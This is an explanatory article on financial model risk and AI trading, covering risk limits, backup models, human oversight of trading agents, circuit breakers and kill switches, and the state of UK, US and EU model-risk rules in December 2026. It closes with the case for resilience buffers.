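A limit can reduce losses even when nobody has identified the risk. If a fund that doesn't borrow may put at most 5% of its capital into one company's shares, it can lose at most that 5% on them, whatever its model predicted. A shop can cap each restocking order at 150 packs of toilet paper. This limits the damage from mistaken orders, but it leaves some customers without toilet paper when demand really is 200 packs, so someone must be able to lift the cap quickly.

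Some risk limits force a firm to trade during a shock. Suppose a fund must keep its typical daily gain or loss to $1 million or less. It can hold $100 million of shares when prices typically move by 1% a day, but it has to sell half of them when prices move by 2%. If many funds have the same rule, their sales make prices more volatile, which further reduces the amount each fund can hold. A cap on holdings that is low enough to restrict funds even in calm periods avoids these forced sales, but it also reduces profits somewhat.

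Spare stock and capital take effect automatically, but backup models need a rule for when to use them. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, suggests a starting point in its *Model risk management principles for banks*. It expects banks to record each model's "operating boundaries", which it defines as the range of the sample data, including how the variables moved together, and to assume a higher risk of error outside them. These boundaries are close to the idea of support, so a rule based on them would cover new combinations of inputs, as in the Dubai storm, but not the shop's first lockdown day.

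The PRA also expects banks to compare important models with alternatives where practicable, and to consider restricting a model that performs badly. An alternative is a useful backup only if it fails in different conditions. On the first lockdown day, a second neural network trained on the same sales would also forecast 50 units, and a rule that sets each order to the previous day's sales would give the same number. By the second day, the rule would order 200 if the shop had also counted the customers it turned away. The rule is much worse in ordinary weeks, because its orders follow every random rise and fall in sales, so a shop would keep it in reserve.

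### Can people take over?

A buyer at a supermarket chain can review a weekly order before it goes out, but human review is much harder in high-speed trading. If an AI agent makes 100 trades a second and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one, checking them all would take 3,000 people working without a break. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an agent "is unlikely to be realistic".

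People can still decide in advance what an agent may do, stop it, and decide when it may restart. But even slow decisions can pile up when a shock sets off more alarms than a firm's staff can review.

### Trading halts for AI

A circuit breaker pauses trading after prices move by a set amount, and a kill switch shuts down a trading system. In her June speech, Breeden asked whether markets need similar guardrails to "limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause market meltdown", but she didn't propose a rule. The Bank of England is experimenting with simulations, together with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, to learn which features of AI agents lead them to herd. That work could also examine the guardrails. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that in April the bank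 cited its testing to reject a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

For now, Breeden says, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. But it may be too late to act once AI dominates trading. In another of Kedrosky's simulations, prices across the market began to move together once AI made up about 6% of it, or even less. He presented this result at the Atlanta Fed too, again with few details.

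Pausing trading can help when fast machines are caught in a feedback loop, because it gives people time to find the fault and look for buyers. It does little about a bank that is still insolvent when trading resumes. The trigger also has to track a measure that reflects the problem. In August 2007, the S&P 500 rose on the Tuesday and the Wednesday while the simulated hedge-fund strategy lost about 4%, so a circuit breaker tied to a large fall in the index would not have paused trading on either day.

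Trading halts can also cause stress. Suppose trading stops when prices have fallen by 7%, and they have already fallen by 6%. A fund that needs cash that day has a reason to sell before the halt, and its sales help to trigger it. AI agents that had learned the rule could all do this within seconds. China's stock exchanges introduced a circuit breaker at the start of 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it had ended trading early on two days. Prices were also falling for other reasons, so the episode is consistent with halts causing stress but doesn't prove that they do.

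Identical kill switches inside firms may be riskier than a market-wide pause. If ten firms' systems all shut down after a 3% loss, the buyers among them leave the market at once while everyone else is still trading. A switch can also stop a fund halfway through closing its positions. If the fund has sold the shares it owned but still has bets against other shares, it is no longer protected against a rise in the market. Firms could reduce both problems by using different thresholds and by restricting a system to trades that reduce its risk instead of shutting it down completely.

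No one knows how learning algorithms would respond to such rules. On the panel in Atlanta, the finance professor Thierry Foucault described experiments in which algorithms learned to set an asset's price. The algorithms typically settled on uncompetitive prices, and the researchers found their behaviour very hard to predict or explain. Regulators would be wise to test a halt in simulated markets with several types of AI before relying on it.

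### What the rules require in December 2026

Bank regulators use the term "model risk" for the danger of basing decisions on wrong or misused models. In Britain, the PRA's *SS1/23* (2023) has applied since May 2024 to banks, building societies and some investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It covers all models that inform business decisions, whatever the technology. The PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) made small changes in April. These firms now assess their stress-test models against the principles in *SS1/23*, and firms have 12 months to comply after first receiving permission to use their own models.

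On April 17, 2026, US regulators replaced their guidance to banks on managing model risk. The old version told banks to test models in scenarios "outside the range of ordinary expectations" and to try extreme inputs. Its cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), also warned that risk estimates can become too optimistic in good times, when the data may not reflect stress. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) has no equivalent instruction. It says testing "may include" data from outside the training sample or from a later period. The regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The new guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, the newest and least tested kinds. The consultancy KPMG reports that the regulators plan to ask for information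 about AI models, including these.

The EU's AI Act takes a broader approach: Article 15 will require high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Backup plans are one permitted way to achieve this. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, while most models that trade shares or forecast demand do not. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

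| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Evidence about unseen conditions |
|---|---|---|
| UK model-risk principles | In effect, as supervisory expectations | Expected: tests on plausible future scenarios and a search for the model's boundaries |
| US guidance of 2011 | Replaced in April 2026 | Recommended: unusual scenarios and extreme inputs |
| US guidance of 2026 | In effect, not enforceable | Optional: data from other samples or later periods |
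| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Not yet applicable to high-risk systems | No specific test |

Of the rules now in effect, only the British principles clearly call for evidence about conditions new to a model. But they refer to "plausible" scenarios, so in 2019 a bank could have left out a nationwide lockdown as implausible. Euro-area banks also face some pressure, because weaknesses that the ECB found in the reverse stress test could raise their capital requirements.

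### Preparing without a forecast

Barth and Schreft argue that for events nobody has conceived of, the goal should be resilience rather than better prediction. They define resilience as the ability to withstand a shock without damage that threatens survival. Policy should keep a system well away from the point beyond which it is too damaged to function. Recovery time also matters, because a financial system that takes too long to recover is of little use.

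Barth and Schreft think markets provide too little of this protection. Nobody can buy insurance against an event that nobody has thought of. Each firm's resilience also depends on that of others, so a bank gains less from its own precautions if the banks it deals with take none. They therefore want governments to act, although they don't think officials are better at spotting danger. A government's size and its power to tax and regulate let it absorb losses that would ruin a firm.

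They recommend policies that adapt as the system changes, cover everyone and address the system as a whole, and give three types of example. Automatic stabilisers respond without a new decision, as unemployment benefits do when people lose their jobs. Buffers, such as bank capital, absorb losses from any cause. A bank with 10 of capital survives a loss of 8 whether it comes from a pandemic, a cyberattack or a faulty model. Backstops, such as emergency lending by a central bank, provide support when buffers run out.

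The drawback is that the extra capacity sits idle most of the time. The toilet paper store needs 67 more packs to meet demand in a panic week. If each pack costs 0.10 a week to keep, the extra stock costs about 350 a year. At a profit of 5 per pack, it earns the store 335 in a panic. With one panic every ten years, the store would spend about ten times what it earns from the extra stock, so it has no commercial reason to hold it. The benefit to customers may be much larger than the store's profit, and Barth and Schreft look to governments because of gaps like this.

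Backup systems would help after a cyberattack or a software failure, but they also cost money to maintain through years in which nothing goes wrong. Breeden asks whether important financial firms should have completely separate systems to switch to, or whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions, as Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme has arranged since 2022.

Resilience still requires judgement about the future, because someone has to choose the size of the buffer. Capital of 10 can't fully absorb a loss of 12, and past losses are an unreliable guide to the size of the next one. Choosing what form the buffer takes also involves a forecast. A stockpile of toilet paper helps in one sort of crisis, while cash helps in most, though not when there is nothing to buy.
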